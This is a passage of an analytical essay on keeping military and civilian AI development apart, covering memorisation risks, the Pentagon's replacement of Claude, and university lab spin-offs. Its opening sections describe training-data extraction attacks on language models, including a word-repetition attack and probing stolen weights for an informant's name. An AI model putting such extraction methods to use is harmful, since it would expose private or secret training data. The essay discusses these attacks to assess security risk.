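The main danger is memorisation. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and sometimes the best way to predict an unusual passage is to store it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a lot of text and picked out the passages to which it assigned unusually high probability. Hundreds were word-for-word copies of its training data, including names and phone numbers, and some had appeared in only one document. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to print training text. About $200 of these requests yielded over 10,000 memorised passages, although OpenAI had trained the model to behave as a polite assistant.

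An attacker may be able to learn a secret by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, even if the model never prints the secret. Suppose an agency trains a model on reports from an informant in a foreign ministry, and a spy steals the weights. The spy could complete the sentence "Our source in the ministry is" with the name of each of the ministry's 400 employees. If one name is far more probable than the rest, the informant is in danger. The result might be wrong, since a minister's name could score highly just because the minister is famous, but a hostile government might act on it anyway.

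The same danger exists inside the Pentagon. An officer cleared to read logistics reports may not be allowed to read reports about informants. A library can restrict access to each document, but a model trained on both kinds of report has one set of weights for all users. Agencies might give each group its own removable module, but the version Roland and colleagues tested would be poorly suited to this because training on the restricted documents also changed the shared core.

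Nobody can reliably remove knowledge from a model's weights after training. Lee and colleagues showed that ordinary unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and comparing a model before and after unlearning can even help an attacker reconstruct what the developer tried to remove. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) cites such an attack, though the original study tested simple models. Nor can anyone inspect the weights and confirm that a particular secret is absent. The only cautious course is to handle the weights as securely as the most secret document in the training set.

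Transfers should therefore go only one way. A copy of the civilian model can be moved to the classified side and trained there, but neither the new weights nor the model's outputs should come back to train a civilian model. The Pentagon's ownership of the documents wouldn't be enough to enforce this, so the contract would also have to cover the trained weights and their outputs.

Fine-tuning with LoRA would make the rule easier to follow, because only its small add-on would contain secrets and the civilian weights would be identical to the company's copy. In Roland's experiments, LoRA add-ons worked about as well as modules when a model needed only one, although the researchers warn that an add-on may be too small to learn a large body of material. The Pentagon would also have to train a new add-on each time it received a new base model, which would be awkward if it kept to Hegseth's 30-day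 schedule.

One-way flow protects civilian users from military data, but it would involve the company more deeply in military work. Its cleared staff, who previously handed over a finished file, would help train models on battlefield assessments. They could also bring back lessons that contain no secrets, such as which training method worked best, much as engineers can already act on what they learn in a military briefing.

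### The case for separate military models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker go further and argue that governments may need to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial foundation models, their term for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and Whittaker works at Signal, the messaging service.

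Their first concern is personal data. Companies train commercial models on large amounts of information about ordinary people, which can also help an army watch a population or draw up a list of targets. A foreign army can also use the public models for this. They also point out that policy debates about AI and weapons have concentrated on hypothetical biological and nuclear attacks, while armies are already using AI for surveillance and targeting.

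Their second concern is whether anyone can vouch for the model. Makers of safety-critical systems normally document where every part came from. A commercial developer can't do that for the billions of web pages a model is trained on or the many people who rate its answers, and any of these could introduce a hidden fault. An enemy can also test the public version to find prompts that might mislead the military one. Some officials have shared these doubts. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, as saying that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

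The proposal asks governments to assess whether they can build military-only models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and protect intelligence better. It does not call for an immediate ban, and it acknowledges that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data.

The Pentagon could find the money for at least one separate model if it believed that its models had to be separate, so cost is not the strongest objection, though it is the most obvious. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts, worth up to $200 million each, would almost certainly not pay for a frontier base model and the research behind it, but the US Navy spent about $13 billion on a single aircraft carrier, the Gerald R. Ford.

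The Pentagon would have more trouble making the model good. A general-purpose model can summarise intercepted messages because it was trained on a very wide range of human writing, including gossip, complaints and jokes. A model trained only on well-documented military text would probably be poor at this. The Pentagon could add the public web to the training data, but that would also bring in the personal information and untraceable pages that Khlaaf and colleagues want to avoid. A separate base model would still deny an enemy a close copy to practise attacks on, but this benefit may be modest, because Khlaaf and colleagues also say that researchers can always construct attacks that work on all existing models.

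Delay is also a serious objection. The Pentagon would need months or years to hire a team, collect data and train a first model, while commercial models kept improving. Officials who believe that rivals are moving quickly will find that hard to accept. Khlaaf and colleagues would answer that a newer model is no advantage if nobody has shown that it is fit for the task. That reply is strong when the task is choosing targets but weak when it is sorting supply requests.

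Existing military models provide only a partial test. EdgeRunner's fine-tunes of OpenAI and Mistral models show that a specialist company can find it worthwhile to start from a civilian base, but they are little evidence of what it could have achieved without one. Khlaaf and colleagues describe Lavender and Gospel, targeting systems used by the Israeli military in Gaza, as error-prone and say they contributed to many civilian deaths. These systems are not foundation models. Keeping a military system apart from commercial models doesn't make it accurate or its use lawful.

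A fairer test would give two teams the same budget and military tasks. One team would build a model from traceable data, and the other would fine-tune a commercial model. Independent testers would compare the models' accuracy, try to extract their training data, and check whether attacks developed on public models worked on either one.

The purpose-built model would be most likely to succeed at a narrow task, such as finding launchers in satellite images. A small team could document all the photographs, specify how many launchers the model should find, and test whether it finds them. Khlaaf and colleagues note that narrow models can outperform general ones at a given task. The Pentagon could therefore start by insulating the systems that help select targets, where an error can kill someone, and keep buying commercial models for translation and paperwork.

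## What military use of these models has shown

The Pentagon spent much of 2026 moving its classified systems from Claude to other companies' models. The move is a fairly good natural experiment on how much a military system depends on one base model. If the Pentagon's software had needed Claude in particular, the change should have taken years or left soldiers without tools they relied on.

The evidence on military use is weaker than the court records. A few officials have spoken publicly, but much of the reporting on operations relies on unnamed sources.

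### How long it took to replace Claude

Unnamed people familiar with the dispute gave the most pessimistic forecasts for replacing Anthropic's tools, in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. Hegseth set a six-month deadline the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave another estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By June 8 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the work on Maven, a military platform built by Palantir, had moved "months ago".

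| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Three months or longer before the military again had such a powerful tool on classified networks | Unnamed sources, February | Maven changed over, probably by July |
| Twelve months or longer to replace the capability | Unnamed sources, February | About 90% of the work moved in six and a half months |
| Six months to hand over to another provider | Hegseth, February 27 | About 10% of the work remained two weeks after the deadline |
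| More than a month to begin the transition | Stanley, March 17 | Seven companies reached classified-network agreements on May 1 |
| More frontier models on GenAI.mil before summer | An unnamed defence official, February | ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31 |

The twelve-month forecast looks too pessimistic, at least for most of the work. But the 90% is Michael's own estimate, and he didn't say whether he was counting users, software systems or something else. In February the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Claude. Michael also had a reason to make the change sound easy, since he had led the negotiations whose failure made it necessary. He forecast that the Pentagon would finish the remaining work by the end of September, but that doesn't establish that it did.

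Some uses of Claude may have been hard to find. A contractor's engineers might have used it to write test software, for instance, without anyone in the Pentagon having a record of it. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to check their systems for Anthropic products and remove them all by September 1, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline, according to an internal memo that the news site Breaking Defense obtained, as reported in TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

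The Pentagon was also better placed to change quickly than most organisations would be. Three other frontier developers already held contracts, and the order came from the defense secretary. The war in Iran probably slowed the work, because commanders have good reason not to change software during a campaign. GenAI.mil handles less sensitive tasks than Maven, but it got its new models later than the official had predicted. This suggests the speed depended on priorities as well as technical difficulty.

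### What the Pentagon had to redo

A source close to Palantir said in March that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. That is believable, because a trained model is a file. Most of the work is changing what people have built around it.

Operators had to reconfigure the data they fed into the model. For example, a program might give Claude a batch of reports, ask for each location as a grid reference and plot the answers on a map. A new model might give latitude and longitude instead, or add a polite sentence before the location, and the map would show nothing. Somebody has to find each of these faults and rewrite the prompt or the program. Intelligence agencies also used Claude widely, so Defense One's sources expected the military to re-examine how it shared data with those agencies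 in real time.

The Pentagon then had to check that the replacement worked as the military expected. An average score isn't enough. If Claude missed five launch sites in a hundred reports and its replacement missed four, the replacement would score better, but the four it missed might be the camouflaged sites that matter most.

Security approval adds time. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes in the department can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

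Users also had to change their habits. Analysts who had worked with Claude for months knew which answers needed a second look. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. If Claude often confused two villages with similar names, an analyst would have learned to check place names, and might now overlook a wrong date. Kahn expects a slightly higher risk early on that people will trust the new model too much. People who had built the most elaborate ways of working with Claude are the most exposed.

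Some of the Pentagon's dependence was on a cloud company rather than on the model. A defence official told Defense One that a key reason Claude reached classified networks first was that it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud for warfighting. Google ran its model on its own cloud, while OpenAI and xAI worked mainly with Microsoft and Oracle. An equally capable rival model could therefore still need months of work before it ran where the military's data was.

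### Why Maven could change models

The Maven Smart System draws on large amounts of classified data to help officers follow a conflict and choose targets. It grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video programme that Google employees protested against in 2018.

Kahn describes Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software. In a system built this way, the platform holds the data, maps and permissions, and provides the screens officers use. When an officer asks which vehicles near a bridge have moved since yesterday, the platform looks up the relevant reports and puts them in the prompt. The platform can send the same prompt to a different model and keep nearly everything else.

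Training models on classified data would make them harder to replace, because the military would have to repeat that training for each new base model.

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading company changes often. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. That may well be true, but the comparison was probably unfair to Claude. The Pentagon had little reason to install new Claude models on systems it was removing Claude from, so users were likely comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude.

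Both replacements Michael named are also commercial models. The Pentagon has shown it can separate its systems from one company within months, but it has made no progress in separating them from the models the public uses. OpenAI's work on its base model now probably helps Maven's users, while Anthropic's should no longer reach them.

Having several models also makes each supplier's refusals less effective. Suppose ChatGPT refuses 20 of an analyst's 100 requests, and Grok refuses only 5 of those 20. If the analyst can use both, Grok will accept the other 15, so OpenAI's training keeps ChatGPT out of those tasks without stopping the military from using AI for them. Michael didn't say whether Maven's users can choose between models for each task. If they can, an auditor should test the whole platform, because one model's refusal rate would be a poor measure of what the platform allows.

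### The military versions on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, shows more clearly how military versions differ from public ones. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude. The three models now on the platform, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

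| Model | Joined | Reported details of the military version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government (Google) | December 2025 | Google had removed some built-in restrictions, according to Semafor |
| ChatGPT Mil (OpenAI) | August 31, 2026 | Chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, with more features to come; OpenAI kept its standard guardrails, according to Semafor |
| Grok (Starshield AI) | August 31, 2026 | xAI had removed some built-in restrictions, according to Semafor |

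The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience" adapted to military needs. It is meant for unclassified, document-heavy work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work said it can handle repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms. None of this requires different model weights. The best-documented differences between the military and public versions of ChatGPT are in the secure environment and the available features, so the two could share a model and still be quite different products.

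Some users find that the military product does less. One official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent anonymously that they get as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil has no API, a connection through which other software can send prompts to a model. An office with 2,000 maintenance reports to sort would therefore have to enter them into the chat window by hand, whereas a private company could write a short program to send them.

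The official also couldn't use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox or build agents, which are AI programs that carry out several steps on their own. But in July the platform's task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access may vary. Another official was happier and now refuses to look at work that staff haven't run through AI at least once.

The twelvefold difference in speed is one person's impression, and it compares different models as well as different features. But the complaint is plausible, since connecting a model to email and other software creates new ways for data to leak and gives security staff more to test. A model that can only chat is slower to work with, but it can do less damage when it makes a mistake.

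### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the forces used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, but it doesn't explain what Claude did. Claude might have translated messages, summarised reports about Maduro's guards or helped to plan the assault, and many people who would accept the translation would object to the planning.

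An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The question alarmed the Pentagon, though Anthropic disputes that it signaled disapproval. Anthropic later swore in court that it could not see the military's prompts, and the question is consistent with that, since a company with access to the logs would not have needed to ask.

There is more evidence about Iran. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the military used Claude in the war there after the Trump administration had ordered agencies to phase it out. Unnamed sources told The Washington Post that Claude was part of Maven, which was providing "real-time targeting and target prioritisation" for the campaign, according to a summary by McNamee of the news site Capital Brief. Bloomberg Government's report on Stanley's estimate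 also describes Anthropic's products as in use in operations in Iran. That is close to official confirmation that the military used Claude, though not of what it used Claude for.

The targeting claim is about Maven as a whole. Claude may have ranked possible targets, or summarised reports that officers or other parts of Maven then used to rank them. Kahn told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it was not connected to anything that could carry out a weapon command. Michael has suggested that the Pentagon uses such models to combine large amounts of intelligence and to predict events and supply needs in a conflict.

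On this evidence, Claude helped people fight a war and may have helped them choose targets. These accounts do not show that it attacked anyone without a human decision, which Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was meant to prevent. An employee would have been wrong to assume that the limit ruled out any role in targeting.

Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says human approval of targets may not be enough. If a machine produces a long list of targets and an officer approves it, the officer has formally made the decision, but the military still relies on the machine to choose, and the officer may not look closely at each name. Asaro told Scientific American that such a system has "automated, essentially, the targeting element". Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown researcher, pointed out that language models also have many "boring applications". Both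 kinds of work can happen on the same platform, and the developer can't see how much of each is taking place.

If a missile hit the wrong building, an investigator trying to find out whether Claude contributed would need the prompts about that building, Claude's answers, and a record of what the officers read before they fired. Only the military and its contractors could have these, so Anthropic's chief executive could honestly say that he doesn't know whether Claude contributed, but that wouldn't be evidence that it didn't.

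The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war after telling Anthropic that its products were a supply-chain risk "effective immediately" (statement quoted in Toropin, 2026). This supports Judge Lin's doubt that officials really feared sabotage, though suddenly removing a tool that officers relied on would also have been dangerous.

Some experienced officers share Anthropic's doubts about the technology. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, called the company's red lines "reasonable" in a post quoted by O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter. He wrote that large language models are "not ready for prime time in national security settings", especially for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government was already using Claude widely, including in classified settings.

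### Interest in Mythos

The Pentagon had already begun looking for replacements for Claude when White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its cyber-defence model, in April. The discussions are evidence that officials were interested in Mythos, but not that it was being used.

*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reports that the designation the court upheld bars Anthropic from military contracts. A civilian agency could still use Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. The same ability would be useful to a military hacker, so whether the work was civilian or military would depend on who had access to the model and what they did with the flaws.

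### Open-weight models

Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* (Hays, 2024) reports, citing people with knowledge of the tests, that military and intelligence agencies were already testing models from Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The tests don't show which open-weight models, if any, the military relies on in 2026, but EdgeRunner's military fine-tunes show that a contractor can readily build on such models.

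Meta at first prohibited military use of its Llama models and later dropped the ban. While the ban was in force, Meta had no technical way to stop an army from copying the weights to an air-gapped network, and it would probably never have found out. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov either, but it could refuse to deliver the next version. A developer that releases its weights openly would have to withhold its next model from everyone to keep it from one army.

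This removes the problem for the Pentagon that Michael complained about most, because no supplier can withdraw a downloaded model or impose new terms on its use. The military can also run a small model on a computer aboard a vehicle or drone, where OpenAI's contract doesn't allow its models to be used. But an enemy can study the same weights, and they could still contain a hidden fault.

Open weights make some outside checking easier, because anyone can test the exact model that a military version started from. If the contractor names that model and releases its own weights, anyone can also measure what the fine-tuning changed. An employee who objects to military use has fewer options at a company that publishes its weights than at Anthropic or OpenAI, because there is no government version to decline to work on and no contract to dispute. The employee would have to oppose publishing the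 weights at all, and withholding them would also keep the model from universities, hospitals and small companies.

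## Organisations that tried to separate military from civilian work

An employee who objects to military work might ask the company to turn its military unit into a separate organisation. Two American universities did this with large laboratories after protests against the Vietnam War. The universities no longer did the work that had caused most of the trouble, but the laboratories continued it.

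### Stanford and SRI

Stanford University set up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do contract research for industry. This work didn't bring in enough money, so a new director sought military contracts. By 1965 nearly two-thirds of SRI's revenue came from the military, according to Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993). Its projects included research on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand.

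In the spring of 1969 a committee of Stanford faculty and students disagreed about what to do with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Most members wanted to sell SRI to itself, on terms that would forbid research on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" subjects. Some preferred to get the best price and spend the money on something good. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and redirect its research, because a sale wouldn't address the research itself. SRI's own staff had little sympathy for any restrictions. In May the trustees voted to sell SRI without restrictions, arguing that they would cripple a first-rate research institute.

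Under the trustees' plan, Stanford would give up control of SRI's military research but continue to earn money from it. SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its gross revenue, up to a total of $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, that was $580,000 a year, and reaching the limit would have taken about 43 years.

The faculty had also voted to end nearly all classified research on campus. One Stanford laboratory closed that autumn, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI, a couple of miles away, with $800,000 in contracts. SRI also kept an account at Stanford's computer centre until February 1971, according to a purchase order in A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*, a collection from the protest movement. Protesters alleged that SRI was using the centre for war research. SRI kept growing after the separation, though INFORMS's *A History of Stanford Research Institute* notes that it struggled to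 find steady revenue without an endowment.

### MIT and the Draper Laboratory

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had more at stake. Its Instrumentation Laboratory designed the guidance systems for the Apollo moon landings and for the Navy's Poseidon nuclear missile. In 1969 that laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that MIT spent on research, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*.

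The fullest account of the separation is *Draper at 25* by Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag (1998). The laboratory published it as a souvenir, so it is good on dates and contracts but probably overstates how well the separation turned out.

In late 1969 MIT decided to take on no new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", though it would still do research that might have defence applications. It gave the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory a year to show that they could work under this rule, and a committee reviewed each research proposal. The committee had doubts about the Instrumentation Laboratory's proposal to design guidance for a new missile, Trident, and delayed it. In May 1970 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that MIT would give up the laboratory, by then renamed after its founder, Charles Stark Draper. Lincoln Laboratory complied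 with the rule and stayed part of MIT.

MIT stopped designing weapons but kept a large defence laboratory. An AI company could adopt the same rule by spinning off the team that makes its government model and keeping the base model. It could then truthfully tell its staff that it builds no weapons.

The separation took three years. Its planners considered employee ownership and a sale to a defence contractor before settling on an independent non-profit corporation. The government agreed to transfer all the contracts. Draper's staff kept their benefits and could still use MIT's libraries, medical department and sports facilities. The laboratory later moved into a new building near MIT. The Boston Globe (1971) put the cost to MIT at $5 million a year in lost overhead payments.

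The missile work went ahead. The Navy gave Draper responsibility for the guidance of the first Trident missile in 1971, while the laboratory was still a division of MIT, and deployed the missile in 1979. Draper later designed guidance for the Air Force's Peacekeeper missile and for Trident II. The souvenir history lists easier decision-making among the benefits of independence, since the laboratory no longer needed a university's approval for its proposals.

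Civilian and military work also stayed mixed inside Draper. For Apollo, its engineers had taken the motion-tracking device from the Polaris missile and made minor changes. After the separation, technology also moved the other way, and in 1976 the Air Force flew a Minuteman missile carrying a test package containing gyroscopes that Draper had first developed with NASA's money. MIT could not have stopped this exchange by changing who owned the laboratory, because the same engineers used the same instruments for both kinds of work.

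### How far the comparison goes

These are only two cases, both from elite universities in the same few years, and historians have studied them because the protests were dramatic. Nobody knows what would have happened if the universities had kept the laboratories. MIT's committee was already delaying the Trident proposal, so continued ownership might have slowed the military work more than separation did. Secret research also conflicts with the open publication that a university exists to support, which gave universities a reason to separate that companies lack.

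Still, the two cases are fairly good evidence that separation doesn't end military work if the military still wants to pay for it and the staff still want to do it. At both universities, many protesters had asked for the work to stop or change direction, but instead it continued under a new owner.

The biggest difference from AI is that Draper left MIT with nearly everything it needed, including the designers, drawings, workshops and industrial partners. It didn't depend on MIT for new gyroscopes, whereas a military AI unit would depend on its former parent for each new base model.

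### Legal tools for a walled-off unit

US security rules let a company put classified work in a separate unit. The government clears organisations as well as individual employees, and a facility clearance makes an organisation eligible to receive classified information. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out the conditions. An organisation can't apply for its own clearance, so a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must have personal clearances.

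A parent company normally needs a clearance at least as high as its subsidiary's. But if the subsidiary will do all the classified work, US federal regulations (eCFR) let the government exclude the parent from classified information instead of granting it a clearance. An AI company could therefore have a cleared subsidiary without its own chief executive ever seeing classified information.

Need-to-know rules add a barrier between individuals. Even a cleared employee may see only the information that a particular classified task requires, and the company must clear no more people than the contract needs.

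All these rules are meant to stop secrets from getting out, so they don't prevent the parent's civilian research from improving the military model. They would protect civilian development from military influence only by accident, when the lesson an engineer wanted to bring back from military work was classified.

The strictest arrangements are for contractors with foreign owners. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) chooses which arrangement to use based on how much power the owner has over the contractor, according to its *Mitigation Agreements*.

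| Arrangement | Foreign owner's position | What changes | Could an AI company adapt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few shares to elect a director | The board formally excludes the owner from secrets | Yes, to exclude the parent's executives |
| Security control agreement | Can name a director but doesn't control the company | Cleared directors and officers oversee classified work | Yes |
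| Special security agreement | Controls the company | The owner keeps a voice in the business, and cleared outside directors monitor its decisions | Yes |
| Proxy agreement | Controls the company | Three cleared US citizens take over nearly all the owner's voting rights | Only if the unit can survive without the owner |
| Voting trust | Controls the company | As with a proxy, but the owner also hands over legal title | Only if the unit can survive without the owner |

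An American AI company doesn't have to use any of these, but it could write similar terms into a subsidiary's charter. The most useful terms for separation are the limits on everyday contact. A company under a proxy agreement allows no routine business visits from its owner, and it must have a plan covering emails, phone calls and video meetings with the owner. An AI company could copy this by logging every contact between its military unit and its base-model team, and by forbidding the unit to pass on military benchmarks or requests. That would block the easiest way for military needs to shape the public model.

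Outside directors could also help. Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, warn companies that a troublesome outside director can be hard to remove and may complain to the government about improper control. But an AI company's staff might want a director who is hard to dismiss and willing to report breaches.

The proxy agreement and voting trust are much harder to adapt because the contractor must be able to operate as a viable business independently of its owner. A factory that makes armour plate from its own designs could do this, but an AI unit that has to get its next model from its owner probably could not.

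### How the AI companies organise government work

In 2025, OpenAI grouped its government work under the name OpenAI for Government. According to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*, a separate legal entity, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, was to perform the company's $200 million Pentagon contract, mostly around Washington. An entity like this can sign contracts and employ staff with security clearances without having its own model. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026, agencies got them through ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's business product.

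OpenAI has also been connecting its military customers with the rest of the company. In November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, to advise its senior leadership. Driscoll had left the Pentagon only two months earlier, and *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an academic who thinks the job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. The job description matters more for separation than the timing does. Part of the job, according to OpenAI, is to help "internal OpenAI teams understand the operational needs of global national security institutions", and the announcement doesn't limit this to teams that make government products.

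Google has the clearest formal split. In 2022, four years after the protest over Project Maven, it created Google Public Sector as a separate legal entity. FedScoop reported that its interim head would report to Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud. It would have its own board, which Google Cloud described as a "feedback channel" for products and services. Kurian said the division would add the cleared staff and facilities "necessary to bid on Pentagon work", according to Futurum Group's *Google Continues to Strengthen its Vertical and Ecosystem Focus*. Google built the division to win more of this work, and nothing in these announcements suggests it was meant to keep the rest of Google out of it.

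Google has separated the computers it provides for military work more fully than the models that run on them. Its air-gapped cloud was already accredited for Top Secret data when it was approved for the Pentagon's Secret data in May 2025, according to Palmer (2025), a Google Public Sector vice president. But military users can run Gemini models on that cloud, and Google sells the same model family to everyone else. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes terms in Google's 2026 contract under which a government request can lead to changes in its safety settings and filters. Engineers who understand Gemini's filters may well work outside the public-sector division, so such requests could draw them into military work.

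Anthropic left most of the deployment of Claude Gov to Palantir and Amazon, so the main division between military and civilian work was between Anthropic and those companies. But Anthropic's chief science officer, as well as its head of public sector, described the model to the California court, which suggests that its central research staff were closely involved with the model before delivery.

Microsoft sells its own services to the Pentagon and runs a cloud that other AI companies use to supply theirs. None of these four companies is known to have a government unit that trains its own base model.

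### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft sold software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to Israel's defence ministry on standard commercial terms. These were ordinary commercial products, with no special military version that Microsoft could separate from the civilian one.

In May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) published the result of a review. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on government clouds that other companies supplied.

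On August 6, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's own cloud (Reuters, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, Dawn, 2025). The Guardian's sources said the military was storing recordings of phone calls there from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid that, and the company hired a law firm to investigate again.

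On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the new review supported parts of the Guardian's report. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith mentioned evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft switched off some cloud storage and AI services for one unit within the ministry but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

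The reviewers never opened the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They relied on Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages. Some of these records probably existed in May, when the first review found nothing. A large storage bill from a Dutch data centre would not stand out to the reviewers unless someone told them what was in the files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

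The reporting also gave the Israeli unit, known as Unit 8200, time to react, so Microsoft's withdrawal of services probably didn't end the surveillance. Microsoft acted 50 days after the story appeared, but the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

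Microsoft could switch the service off, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. Microsoft might not be able to cut off the Pentagon in the same way, because President Trump's June 2026 memorandum is meant to prevent suppliers from disabling military AI.

### A company that spins off its military unit

Suppose an AI company follows MIT's example. It moves 300 people, its government contracts, its military fine-tuning data and a copy of its current weights into a new company. The new company has its own board, and the parent keeps no shares.

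At first this works well. The new company can fine-tune the model, test it, install it on classified networks and keep its cleared staff on site. The parent's employees no longer attend military briefings or work at combatant commands, and none of them needs a clearance.

Eight months later the parent releases a much better base model. The Pentagon will want an equally good one within Hegseth's 30-day deadline and can switch suppliers if it has to wait, so the new company needs a better model quickly.

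The new company could train its own base model. But if that cost $2 billion and the company earned $400 million a year, a single training run would use up five years' revenue before it paid any staff. Small purpose-built models wouldn't replace a general-purpose one. The company could also start from an open-weight model or buy one from a rival. Either option would free the parent's researchers from military work but put another company's researchers in their place.

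The new company would most likely license the base model from its former parent. Every improvement the parent's researchers made would then reach the military about a month after it reached the public, much as before the spin-off.

The licence could still give some objectors part of what they want. The parent could deliver the same weights it uses for its other products, refuse military benchmarks and requests, and charge a fixed price instead of taking a share of military revenue the way Stanford did. These terms would protect civilian development from military influence better than anything the frontier companies are known to do now.

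They would also cut off useful information. If soldiers found that the model invented map references when given very long prompts, an ambulance service using the public version would want to know. The licence should therefore let the new company report dangerous faults, with the secrets removed, even though each report would give the parent a little of what was learned from military use.

The parent would also have to decide whether to keep its red lines. When Stanford's trustees sold SRI without restrictions, they gave up their say over its research. An AI company would have more power than Stanford did, because the spin-off would depend on it for every new model. The parent could ban mass surveillance in the licence and withhold the next model if the spin-off broke the ban. But the Pentagon wants all lawful uses and would object to the ban just as it objected to Anthropic's, so the dispute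 would continue over the licence. If the parent dropped the ban to stay out of military decisions, its researchers would still be improving the military's model, and the company would have no say in how anyone used it.

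## Staff letters, resignations and the case for objecting

Employees who object to military AI have mostly asked their company to turn the contract down, and have rarely asked it to spin off a unit. Google turned a contract down in 2018 but refused to do so in 2026.

### From Project Maven to the classified deals

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and dropped its bid for another contract worth $10 billion, as the former Google researcher Alex Turner recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). But the Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and years later the military used Maven with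 Claude in Iran.

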